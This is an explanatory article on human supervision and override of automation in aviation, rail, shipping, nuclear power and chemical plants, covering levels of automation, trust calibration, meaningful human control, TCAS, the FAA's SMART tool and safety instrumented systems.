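# Human control over AI and automation in safety-critical industries other than driving

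## What does it mean to delegate a decision to a machine and still control it?

Human control over automation is the ability of people to direct, supervise and, where necessary, overrule machines that do work people once did. Engineers, lawyers, philosophers and researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with technical systems) all study it. It matters most in safety-critical industries, where a wrong decision can kill people or cause serious damage: aviation, shipping, railways, power generation, chemicals, electricity supply, medicine and the armed forces. In each, an operator such as a pilot, clinician, ship's officer or plant worker supervises a machine and can usually override it, which means stopping, reversing or replacing what it is doing. Automation includes both machines that follow fixed rules written by an engineer and learned systems, whose behaviour comes from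 training on data. Most of the evidence on human control comes from the fixed-rule kind, which has been in cockpits and control rooms for decades longer.

An example from the late 1970s illustrates most of the problem. Commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate, and a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was developing computer-controlled arms that might do some of their work. One demonstration task was to take a nut off a bolt and put it in a box. The operator first pressed buttons to teach the arm to go to the nut, grasp it with a set force, turn it half a circle and pull. Strong resistance meant the nut was still on the thread, so the program released it and turned again until the arm met little resistance, which meant the nut was free. After the teaching was done, a single button ran the whole sequence while the operator watched.

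The operator could intervene by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control stick, a "master" arm whose movements the working arm copied under manual control. But by then the two arms were usually in different positions, and manual control could not resume until they matched again.

### Supervisory control and its levels

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. A machine with its own sensors and computer acts alone for short periods under restricted conditions. A person plans the work, gives the machine orders, monitors it, and from time to time intervenes by reprogramming it or operating it directly. The MIT group also distinguished sharing control, where the person and computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading control, where one hands the task over to the other completely. Most of the hard questions about overrides concern traded control, because an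 operator who has handed over a task no longer learns its current state by doing it.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out a ten-level scale of how much the operator has handed over to the computer. A teleoperator is a remotely controlled vehicle or arm. Later researchers usually word the scale roughly as follows.

| Level | What the machine does |
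|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person makes and carries out every decision |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out that option if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
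| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

A single number can't fully describe how automated a task is, since a machine may do nearly all of one part and none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. They judge the choice of levels first by its effect on the operator's workload, awareness, vigilance and skill, and only then by factors such as the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

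The collision warning system on airliners, known as TCAS, shows how the two schemes differ. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft (acquiring information) and estimates how soon they will come too close (analysis). If the danger is serious, it issues one instruction, such as to climb or descend (decision). On most aircraft the pilot then flies the manoeuvre by hand (action). On the older, ten-level scale, the whole system is at level 4 because it gives one recommendation. In the four-stage scheme, it is almost fully automatic in the first two stages, at level 4 in the third and at level 1 in the fourth. On some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre, and the crew can disconnect it. This changes only the fourth stage, but it moves the whole system to around level 6 or 7 on the ten-level scale, and neither level quite describes a machine that a person can interrupt in mid-action.

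International rules tell pilots to follow the instruction at once, even against an air traffic controller's orders, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Level 4 describes what the equipment does, not how much freedom the pilot has.

According to Sheridan's textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he and Verplank proposed the scale to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and never meant it as a guide to design. Later researchers have doubts about the stage model as well. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critique by human factors researcher David Kaber, agreed that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Both schemes are sound descriptions of what a machine does, but they don't reliably predict how well a person will supervise it. They are still widely used. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework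 (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces its autonomy levels back to the 1978 scale. At the fourth of its five levels, the agent involves its user only to get approval in specified risky situations.

### In, on and out of the loop

A coarser classification has three categories, based on the person's role. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene. With a human out of the loop, it acts and no person can intervene in time. Levels 1 to 5 put the person in the loop, level 6 puts them on it, and level 10 leaves them out. Levels 7 to 9 could be on or out of the loop, because the category depends on the speed of the process as much as on the design. If a machine acts and then reports, its operator is on the loop when the action takes an hour, but out of it when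 the action takes a tenth of a second and nobody can undo it.

Psychologists also use "out-of-the-loop problem" to mean the loss of awareness that makes an operator slow or wrong when taking over. This sense of "loop" is easy to confuse with the one that describes an operator's assigned role. An operator can be on the loop according to the design documents and still not know what the machine has been doing for the past hour.

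Few people would want a person supervising every automated system. Researchers at Oxford and Bristol, in *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems*, point out that societies accept traffic lights that no one supervises, while a person would almost certainly monitor an anaesthetic even if a machine handled parts of the job. They treat the choice as a balance of risks. They also ask whether a person can actually provide the level of oversight that is necessary, which designers can easily forget to consider.

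### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Whether an operator uses an override depends partly on what they think of the machine. In a 2004 review of research on trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Trust differs from reliance, which is what the operator actually does with the machine, and from trustworthiness, which is how well the machine performs and under what conditions.

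Trust, reliance and trustworthiness often do not go together. A pilot who doubts a collision warning but follows it because the rules require it relies on the warning without trusting it. A nurse who trusts an infusion pump may still check every dose because the hospital requires it. Lee and See held that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because workload, time pressure and the effort of doing the job by hand also matter. A survey in which operators report high trust is therefore weak evidence of how they will behave, and no evidence that the machine is trustworthy.

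The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the situation warrants. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named the main ways people fail to do this. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help, often after too many false alarms. They also used the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people who must work with it, so poor reliance is not always the operator's fault.

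### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control", which came out of the debate on autonomous weapons, means that a person must be able to influence and answer for what a system does, not merely be present. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology published the most developed philosophical account of it in 2018. Liu and Xu (2025) explain in *Human-controllable AI* that the two philosophers started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own.

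Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for human control of machines. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

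Human control failed in the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, which killed 346 people. One of the main causes was MCAS, software that moved the aircraft's stabiliser without human supervision. It pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor while the pilots were struggling to climb, so it tracked neither their reasons nor the facts. Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manuals before the first crash, so nobody in that cockpit could have met the tracing condition.

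On this account, however, a well-designed machine might satisfy both tracing and tracking while the person at the console can do nothing, because tracing does not require the responsible person to be the operator and tracking does not require anyone to intervene at the time. This may be acceptable for an airbag, but it is a poor description of control where a safety case counts on the operator to step in. Liu and Xu note that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition, and that the United States has criticised the concept as subjective and ambiguous. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) defines it for safety-critical industries as the ability of people to control a whole system, including its technology and organisation, so as to avoid accidents, within the known limits of human abilities. The last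 qualification is the important one because it makes a moral standard testable against evidence.

For an operator who is supposed to intervene, the literature yields five practical conditions.

1. The operator has the information. Displays and alarms must reveal what the process and the automation are doing. An automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it, until the trend is beyond control.
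2. The operator has the understanding to interpret that information, including a sense of where the machine is likely to fail. Learned systems make this harder, because their reasoning is often opaque and they may perform badly on data unlike their training data.
3. There is time. Johnsen and Park observe that in a crisis a person can need ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly.
4. The operator has the skill to do the task, or to bring it to a safe stop, without the machine.
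5. The operator has the authority and the means to intervene. European data protection regulators, interpreting a legal duty of human intervention, asked for someone with the "authority and competence to change the decision".

An operator who lacks any one of these can override the machine only in theory. The conditions also depend on one another. The Oxford and Bristol researchers describe "quasi-automation", in which people rubber-stamp a machine's output because their employer has given them too little training or time. People may do this even when they have full authority to reject the output.

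### Why automation undermines the conditions

Automation tends to remove several of the conditions that people need to control it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made this argument about process plants and flight decks, and it has shaped research in the field since. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, often the hardest ones, and must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

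Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. Operators also have to take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than usual. Knowledge is affected too, because people easily recall only what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

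A person taking over from the computer also needs to know the current state of the plant. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a supervisor who must act within a minute does not have that understanding. If the computer decides faster than a person can, and on more variables, Bainbridge writes that the person monitoring it "has been given an impossible task". They can judge whether its decisions look acceptable but cannot check in real time that they are correct. Managers may also have installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate.

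She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed plant, but it fits her point that people value knowing they can take over, and that a boring job with a lot of responsibility and no chance to practise is among the worst kinds. Her remedies included a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator training where that was impossible. Because the most successful systems hardly ever need intervention, they may need the largest investment in training. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted reliable automatic protection. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

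The argument explains the mechanism well but offers little quantitative evidence. It draws on a modest number of earlier studies, some only two or three years old when it was written, and does not show how quickly skills fade or how often takeovers fail.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to the ten-level scale's assumption that each step towards automation is a step away from human control. In work published in 2020, he put the two on separate axes. A piano has high human control and little automation, while an airbag has the reverse. A modern digital camera has high levels of both, since it sets focus and exposure by itself while the photographer chooses the picture and can change the settings. Designers can therefore err in two separate ways, by providing too much automation or too much human control. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence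 (HCAI)*, builds on this approach and reports Shneiderman's worry that treating AI as a "teammate" risks a loss of human oversight.

This criticism of the scale is right and gives designers a better target, but it only partly answers Bainbridge. The photographer exercises control with every picture and sees the result at once, whereas a plant operator may need the override once in several years. Keeping the person involved can also hurt performance. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which operators did worse with computer help, because they made the decisions anyway and had the extra work of checking the computer. High automation and high control can coexist, most plausibly where people use their control often enough to stay good at it.

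## Which decisions do machines take in aircraft, ships and trains?

Pilots, train drivers and ships' officers all supervise automation, but switching it off has different consequences for each. A train can stop and stay where it is. A ship can slow down or hold its position if it has enough room. An aircraft has to keep flying, so someone must immediately take over whatever the automation stops doing.

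Researchers know far more about some of these operators than others. *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation* (Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) reviews work on trust, awareness, takeover and training. Of the selected studies, 41 concerned roads, 21 aviation, nine shipping and three rail.

### Autopilots and flight management

On an airliner, the crew enter the route into the flight management system before departure, and the system works out an efficient climb, cruising height, speed and descent. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to follow that plan, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. In flight, the crew can let the flight management system decide when to turn and change speed, or they can set a heading, height or speed themselves for the autopilot to follow.

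Pilots can override the autopilot by giving it a new target or by pressing a disconnect button on the control column or sidestick. They then fly by hand, although Airbus flight control computers still enforce limits that pilots can override on a Boeing. In cruise, the crew often have minutes to diagnose a problem. In an automatic landing in fog, an aircraft descending at 700 feet a minute covers its last 100 feet in under ten seconds, and the main override is to abandon the landing and climb away.

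Garmin's Autoland, available on some small aircraft, takes over more from the pilot than any airliner autopilot does. A passenger can start it with a button if the pilot collapses, or it can start by itself when the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport, announces its plan by radio, lands and shuts down the engine. A pilot who recovers can cancel it by disconnecting the autopilot. It first landed an aircraft in a real emergency in December 2025, near Denver. Airliners rely on a second pilot if one is incapacitated, although manufacturers have sought permission to leave one pilot alone at the controls in cruise.

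### Collision avoidance: TCAS and ACAS X

Pilots have much less time to respond to a warning from TCAS, the airliner collision warning system, than to a fault in cruise. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes TCAS as the last of three layers of protection. The first is airspace design, such as having eastbound flights use odd-numbered altitudes and westbound flights even ones. The second is air traffic controllers, who keep aircraft apart. TCAS is needed when both have failed, usually in the last minute before a possible collision. US regulators made it compulsory on large aircraft after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986.

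The system works as follows.

1. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft every five seconds, or every second if the threat is higher. The delay before a reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the other aircraft's height.
2. It projects both flight paths forward at constant velocity and estimates the time to their closest point of approach. In its simplest form, this is the distance divided by the closing speed, τ = r / v. Two airliners six nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 6/900 of an hour, or 24 seconds.
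3. If the time and the expected miss distance are both small enough, TCAS issues a traffic alert. A voice says "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft turns amber on the display. Slides from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put the time threshold at 20 to 48 seconds. The crew look for the other aircraft and prepare to act, but must not manoeuvre yet.
4. At 15 to 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to the crew. To choose between up and down, it simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, each starting after a five-second delay for the pilot to react. It picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap at the closest point.
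5. It then simulates the instructions available in that direction and picks the mildest one that achieves the required gap. This might be to level off, or to descend at 1,500 feet a minute or more.
6. It keeps recalculating, and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the instruction.

TCAS also applies a distance threshold, which is 0.2 to 1.1 nautical miles for an instruction, because time alone would miss some dangerous encounters. Two aircraft half a nautical mile apart and closing at 20 knots are 90 seconds from meeting, which is longer than any of the time thresholds, but a small turn by either could bring them together sooner. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two systems exchange their chosen directions by data link so that the aircraft do not both climb.

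Pilots have little time to respond. A descent of 1,500 feet a minute is 25 feet a second. If the instruction comes 25 seconds before the closest point and the pilot reacts in five, the aircraft can descend at most 500 feet in the remaining 20 seconds, and somewhat less because it takes time to reach that rate. If the pilot takes ten seconds to react, the most it can descend is 375 feet, a quarter less.

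The rules leave pilots little discretion to depart from the instructions of TCAS, the collision-avoidance system. They are physically able to do so, as one crew did in 2002 when they obeyed a controller instead and collided with another aircraft over Überlingen, Germany. According to guidance republished by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond to an instruction in effect takes responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart. The wording of instructions also matters because pilots have so little time. In version 7.1 of TCAS, designers replaced the spoken instruction "Adjust vertical speed" with "Level off" to make it clearer, according to an FAA booklet on the system.

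TCAS consists mostly of if-then rules that engineers wrote by hand. Each rule is readable, but Katz and colleagues point out that changing one can affect the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. The system also gives many nuisance alerts in busy airspace near airports, because traffic is denser than its designers assumed in the 1990s. Its successor, ACAS X, is meant to fix both problems.

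TCAS works from a single best estimate of where the other aircraft is, while ACAS X works from a set of weighted possibilities. Its designers specify how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and assign a cost to each bad outcome: a very large one to a collision, and smaller ones to an unnecessary alert or a change of instruction. A computer then works backwards from the closest point to find the instruction with the lowest expected cost in every situation. This method is called dynamic programming, and its central equation is:

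J(s) = minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

Here *s* is the present situation, *a* is an instruction, and *C* is its immediate cost. *P* is the probability that situation *s′* comes next, and *J* is the expected total cost from then on.

ACAS X's designers compute its logic from an explicit model and fix it before the aircraft flies, so it is not quite a learned system, but nobody writes its individual responses as rules either. Pilots will notice little difference, since the version for airliners keeps the same alerts and presentation, according to Europe's ATM Master Plan. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lets operators install either system. Versions for drones can also command turns, but no authority had approved them for European airspace when EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) came out.

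Jet traffic grew eightfold between 1970 and 2025, while the rate of mid-air collisions fell by a factor of nearly 100, to about one in 650 million flight hours. But TCAS only became widespread in the mid-1990s, and radar, transponders and procedures also improved over these decades, so we can't tell from this trend how much of the drop is due to TCAS.

### Planning air traffic with the FAA's SMART tool

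Air traffic controllers still decide how to keep aircraft apart. In the United States, a new AI tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART) is used earlier, when airlines and the FAA plan routes and schedules. The Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announced in June that Air Space Intelligence would build it under a 12-year, $875 million contract. WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reported that the FAA launched SMART on 21 September at the three main airports serving Washington.

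SMART uses about 200 data streams, such as airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed capacity. It then recommends other routes or departure times. Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that staff at a round-the-clock operations centre review each recommendation before passing it on, and local facilities can reject it. Much of this happens before an aircraft leaves the gate, so people may have minutes or hours to decide.

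Both the agency and the supplier say people remain in charge. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the tool as a planning layer and leaves controllers responsible for separation. Phillip Buckendorf, the supplier's chief executive, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that "the machine never makes a decision." Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has described the tool less consistently. He essentially called it "dumb AI", according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool nationally*, but credited it with "super intelligence" in a statement to a Dallas newspaper.

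The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said at the launch that it had taken no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and so could not say how it would affect its members. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), lawmakers asked the FAA on 9 October to pause the tool, saying that front-line staff had received at most a few days' notice of the launch. Transportation officials say that employees received training before the tool spread beyond Washington.

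The lawmakers also asked whether a controller could override a recommendation after the facility's managers had accepted it, and how the FAA would record this. The official assurances do not settle that point. A controller may keep full authority over separation and still have to handle a traffic flow that someone else approved based on a SMART recommendation.

On 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en route centres, which handle high-altitude traffic. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House hearing on 1 December that validation was continuing and that airlines and others had asked to test the tool on more routes. When a lawmaker asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand, Bedford named none, but said the project had its own safety officer and ran separately from controllers' systems, according to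 MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, said aviation labour groups contradicted the FAA's claim that controllers' procedures had not changed.

Three days after the expansion, a failure at the FAA stopped departures nationwide for nearly five hours. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reported that Bedford traced the failure to a contractor's attempt to install communications equipment on a faulty fibre-optic line, although the timing had drawn attention to SMART.

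The published results are limited. The government says the tool has helped to reroute about 180 flights, saving each an average of about 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is about 30 hours of flying time in total, while the FAA handles more than 40,000 flights a day. Davis attributes the savings to the Washington phase, but *New FAA Artificial-Intelligence Software Is Helping Cut Flight Delays at DFW Airport*, in The Dallas Morning News, describes the flights as spread across the country. The newspaper also reports that a cargo flight from Tampa reached Dallas–Fort Worth 12 minutes early after controllers accepted a shorter route. The department did not give the date or the operator.

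At the hearing, Bedford also described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture and forced 19 flights to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners avoid it, though that is hypothetical. None of these figures measures how often SMART gives poor advice or how often staff reject its advice. The rejection rate would be especially useful for judging human control, but only alongside the rate of poor advice. If staff rarely reject a recommendation, the advice may be excellent or they may not be checking it.

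### Trains and the four grades of automation

Railways can leave more decisions to machines than airlines can, because a train follows a fixed track and can usually stop safely. International standards define four grades of automation (GoA), based on what staff on board still have to do.

| Grade | What the machine does | Staff on board | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA 1 | Brakes if the driver exceeds a speed limit or passes a stop signal | A driver, who does everything else | Many main lines |
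| GoA 2 | Drives the train from one station to the next and stops it | A driver, who starts the train, watches the track and handles faults | Victoria line, London |
| GoA 3 | Also starts the train, with no one in the cab | An attendant, who works the doors and can drive in an emergency | Docklands Light Railway, London |
| GoA 4 | Runs the whole service, including the doors | None needed | Line 14, Paris Metro |

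At GoA 1 the machine already makes one final decision, because its automatic train protection applies the brakes whether or not the driver agrees. A 1987 crash near Baltimore shows why railways want this. Conrail locomotives ran past a stop signal into the path of a passenger train, and 16 people died. According to Papadimitriou and colleagues, the crew had apparently ignored visual and audible warnings in the cab. The locomotives had no equipment to brake automatically.

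At GoA 2 the driver can brake at any time, but may see a danger too late to stop. A metro train travelling at 80 km/h and slowing by one metre per second every second needs about 22 seconds and 250 metres to stop. At the same rate, a high-speed train travelling at 300 km/h needs almost 3.5 kilometres, much further than its driver can see. In 2009 a Washington metro train under automatic control hit a stationary train that the signalling system had failed to detect. The driver braked when the other train came into view, but nine people died. The metro then went back to manual driving for about 15 years.

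In a GoA 4 metro, controllers in a control room hold the override. They can stop a train or cut the power to a section of track, and they deal with faults that a driver would once have handled. Typically, the train first stops by itself, or continues to the next station if it safely can, since passengers are easier to help at a platform than in a tunnel. Controllers check the fault reports and cameras and talk to passengers over an intercom. They may be able to reset or isolate the faulty equipment and restart the train remotely. If this fails, roving staff travel to the train and drive it slowly from a panel that is normally locked, or another train pushes it to a station. Controllers cut the power before anyone walks along the track.

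The brakes therefore act within seconds, while people may take many minutes to sort out the fault. This works well as long as the automation detects the fault. In Yokohama in 2019, a driverless train left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit a buffer stop, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors. No staff were on board to brake, and the control room had no time to react.

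### Ships with small crews or none

On a conventional ship, the autopilot holds a heading or follows a planned track. The radar calculates the closest point of approach to other ships, much as TCAS does for aircraft, but it only warns the officer on watch. The officer chooses the manoeuvre under the international collision regulations and has far longer to decide than a pilot. Two ships six nautical miles apart and closing at 30 knots would meet in 12 minutes, compared with 24 seconds for the two airliners. The officer has less time in harbours and narrow straits, and a large ship may need several kilometres to stop.

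Newer ship navigation systems choose changes of course or speed and carry them out. If a ship has little or no crew, people supervise it from a remote operations centre on shore. They receive camera images, radar data, the positions of nearby ships and engine readings. They can change the route, speak to other ships and port authorities by radio, or steer the vessel themselves. If the communications link fails, nobody on shore can override the vessel's systems, so designers give it a fallback, such as slowing down or holding its position.

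Most vessels that sail with nobody on board are small and do survey or inspection work. Fugro, a Dutch survey company, has sailed its 12-metre Blue Essence boats without crews since the early 2020s. Norway's 24-metre Reach Remote vessels, which carry underwater robots, can stay at sea for weeks without a crew. Cargo and passenger operators have been more cautious, and large ocean-going cargo ships still carry crews. The electric container ship *Yara Birkeland* and two electric ferries that carry trailers across the Oslofjord entered service in 2022 with crews, whom the owners planned to remove in stages. A Belgian company, Seafar, steers inland barges from shore so that they can sail with smaller crews. In Japan, the ferry *Olympia Dream Seto* began commercial trips under automatic navigation in December 2025, also with a crew.

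It is not settled how many ships one person can watch. Someone steering a ship remotely can safely attend only to that ship, but much of the economic case for removing crews depends on each operator supervising several. MUNIN, a European research project that ended in 2015, planned for six ships per operator.

The problem with such ratios is that more than one ship may need the operator at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each of six ships needs the operator's full attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. At least two will then need it at once about 3.3% of the time, or some 47 minutes a day. With three ships, the figure falls to about 10 minutes. The real overlap could be greater, because fog or a communications failure may affect all the ships together. A ratio that is safe on a quiet fjord may also be unsafe in a busy port, so national authorities still have to judge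 individual operations, even with the International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships to guide them.

Norwegian researchers doubt that a remote override is enough. "Meaningful human control is not just a symbolic emergency button," says Gunhild Sætren in Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*. Jooyoung Park, who works at a Norwegian shore control laboratory, wants displays that let an operator grasp a vessel's situation at a glance. These arguments are about design and do not show that any particular control centre is unsafe. They apply especially to someone who supervises several ships, because that person must first work out which one has the problem.

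The table compares the main systems in the three modes. The times are typical and depend on speed, surroundings and the type of fault.

| Mode and system | What the machine decides | What the operator can do | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft: autopilot and flight management | How to follow the route, height and speed | Set a new target, or disconnect and fly by hand | Often minutes in cruise; seconds near the ground |
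| Aircraft: TCAS or ACAS X | Whether to climb, descend or level off, and how fast | Fly differently, but the rules allow this only if following the instruction would be dangerous | 15 to 35 seconds, with a response expected in about five |
| Air traffic: SMART | Which routes and departure times to recommend | Reject the recommendation | Minutes to hours |
| Trains: GoA 1 and 2 | When to brake for safety; at GoA 2, also how to drive between stations | Brake at any time | Seconds, often fewer than the train needs to stop |
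| Trains: GoA 3 and 4 | When to start, stop and, at GoA 4, open the doors | Stop the train from on board (GoA 3) or from the control room | Seconds to prevent a collision; minutes to deal with a stopped train |
| Ships: conventional autopilot | How to hold a heading or track | Steer by hand or change speed | Minutes in open water; less in port |
| Ships: remote or autonomous operation | Course and speed, including some manoeuvres to avoid collisions | Change the route or steer from shore while the link works | Minutes in open water; less in port or when several ships need help |

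## Which decisions do machines take in power stations, chemical plants and electricity grids?

A power station or chemical plant can usually stop, but stopping does not always make it safe. A nuclear reactor goes on producing heat after its chain reaction ends, and some chemical reactions continue after the feed valve closes. An electricity grid cannot stop without blacking out its customers. Engineers in all three industries divide control into layers, and they leave the fastest and most drastic decisions to machines that act without human approval.

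A tank filling with liquid shows how the layers work. Routine control adjusts the inlet valve to hold the level at, say, 60%. If the level reaches 80%, an alarm alerts the operator, who can close the valve by hand or stop the pump. If it reaches 90%, an automatic protection system with its own sensor shuts a second valve. If the level rises by one percentage point a minute, the operator has ten minutes between the alarm and the automatic shutdown.

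Layered protection only works if one layer can fail without disabling the others. At the Buncefield fuel depot near London in 2005, a gauge stuck while a tank was filling with petrol. The control-room alarms relied on the same gauge, so they didn't sound. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it needed a padlock to hold a lever in its working position, and nobody had fitted one. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people.

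### How a nuclear reactor shuts itself down

Nuclear engineers call an automatic shutdown a trip or scram. In a typical pressurised water reactor, the most common type, it works as follows.

1. Four separate sets of sensors measure quantities such as the coolant's pressure and flow and the number of neutrons, which indicates how fast the chain reaction is running.
2. Each set compares its readings with fixed limits and votes for a shutdown if a reading passes one.
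3. If at least two of the four sets vote for a shutdown, circuit breakers open and cut the current to the devices that hold the control rods above the core.
4. The rods, which absorb neutrons, fall into the core within a few seconds and end the chain reaction.

A power cut also releases the rods, which shuts down the reactor. In a boiling water reactor, where the rods enter from below, stored hydraulic pressure pushes them in.

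Voting protects against both missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose each of the four sets misses a real danger 1% of the time and wrongly votes for a shutdown 1% of the time, independently of the others. The system misses the danger only if at least three sets miss it, which has a probability of about 4 × 0.01³, or four in a million. A false shutdown needs at least two wrong votes, which has a probability of about 6 × 0.01², or six in 10,000. With a single set, both probabilities would be one in 100. The calculation fails if all four sets share a fault, such as the same software error. Many plants therefore have a backup system that uses different technology.

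Operators can trip the reactor by hand at any time, but they normally cannot stop an automatic trip. IEEE 603, a US standard for nuclear safety systems, requires a protective action to finish once it has started. Operators may block certain trips during start-up, when limits meant for very low power would otherwise keep them from raising the reactor's power. On the ten-level scale, an automatic trip is at about level 7, because the machine acts and then informs the operator.

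Cooling must continue after the trip because radioactive decay still produces heat, initially about 6% or 7% of the reactor's full heat output. In a reactor with a full heat output of 3,000 megawatts (MW), decay produces around 200 MW at first and about 40 MW an hour later. The protection system therefore also starts emergency cooling when it detects certain faults, such as a leak.

Designers must then show that the plant will stay safe for a set period even if the operators do nothing. In Germany and Britain this period is typically 30 minutes. The European EPR design allows 30 minutes before anyone must act in the control room and an hour before anyone must act elsewhere in the plant. Westinghouse's AP1000, which cools itself by gravity and natural circulation, is designed to need no operator action for 72 hours. Operators may still act sooner, and at Three Mile Island in 1979 they made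 the accident worse by cutting back emergency cooling. But the rule gives them time to work out what has happened, which is much of what Bainbridge wanted from automatic protection.

The rule covers only the accidents designers planned for. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out most of the power for cooling, and operators had to improvise for days.

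Spain's national grid collapsed on 28 April 2025. According to the *Summary Report on the Events and Actions of the NPPs* (2026) by CSN, the Spanish nuclear regulator, all four running reactors shut down automatically because the frequency of the power supply to their coolant pumps fell too low. Emergency diesel generators started at every site. One at the Trillo plant failed, and another started in its place. Many alarms never activated because the grid's voltage and frequency changed too quickly for the alarms' built-in time delays. CSN found that control-room staff followed their procedures correctly. Outside power returned after five to 15 hours.

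### Safety instrumented systems in chemical plants

The chemical industry calls its automatic protection a safety instrumented system. A sensor measures a condition such as temperature, a logic unit decides whether the reading has passed a limit, and a valve or switch brings the process to a safe state. For example, the system might cut off the feed to a reactor that is too hot. This equipment is normally separate from the routine controls.

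Two international standards, IEC 61508 and its process-industry version, IEC 61511, grade each function by safety integrity level (SIL). The levels below apply to functions that a plant needs less often than about once a year.

| Level | Probability that the function fails when needed | How much it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
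| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 (rare in chemical plants) | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The probability depends on maintenance as well as design. A shut-off valve may sit open for years, so nobody knows it has jammed until a test or an emergency. On average, a hidden fault lasts half the interval between tests, which gives a simple approximation for a single device:

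probability of failure when needed ≈ λT / 2

Here λ is the rate of hidden dangerous faults and *T* is the time between tests. With one such fault per century and a test every year, the probability is 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005, which is within SIL 2. If managers extend the interval to four years, the probability rises to 0.02 and the valve meets only SIL 1.

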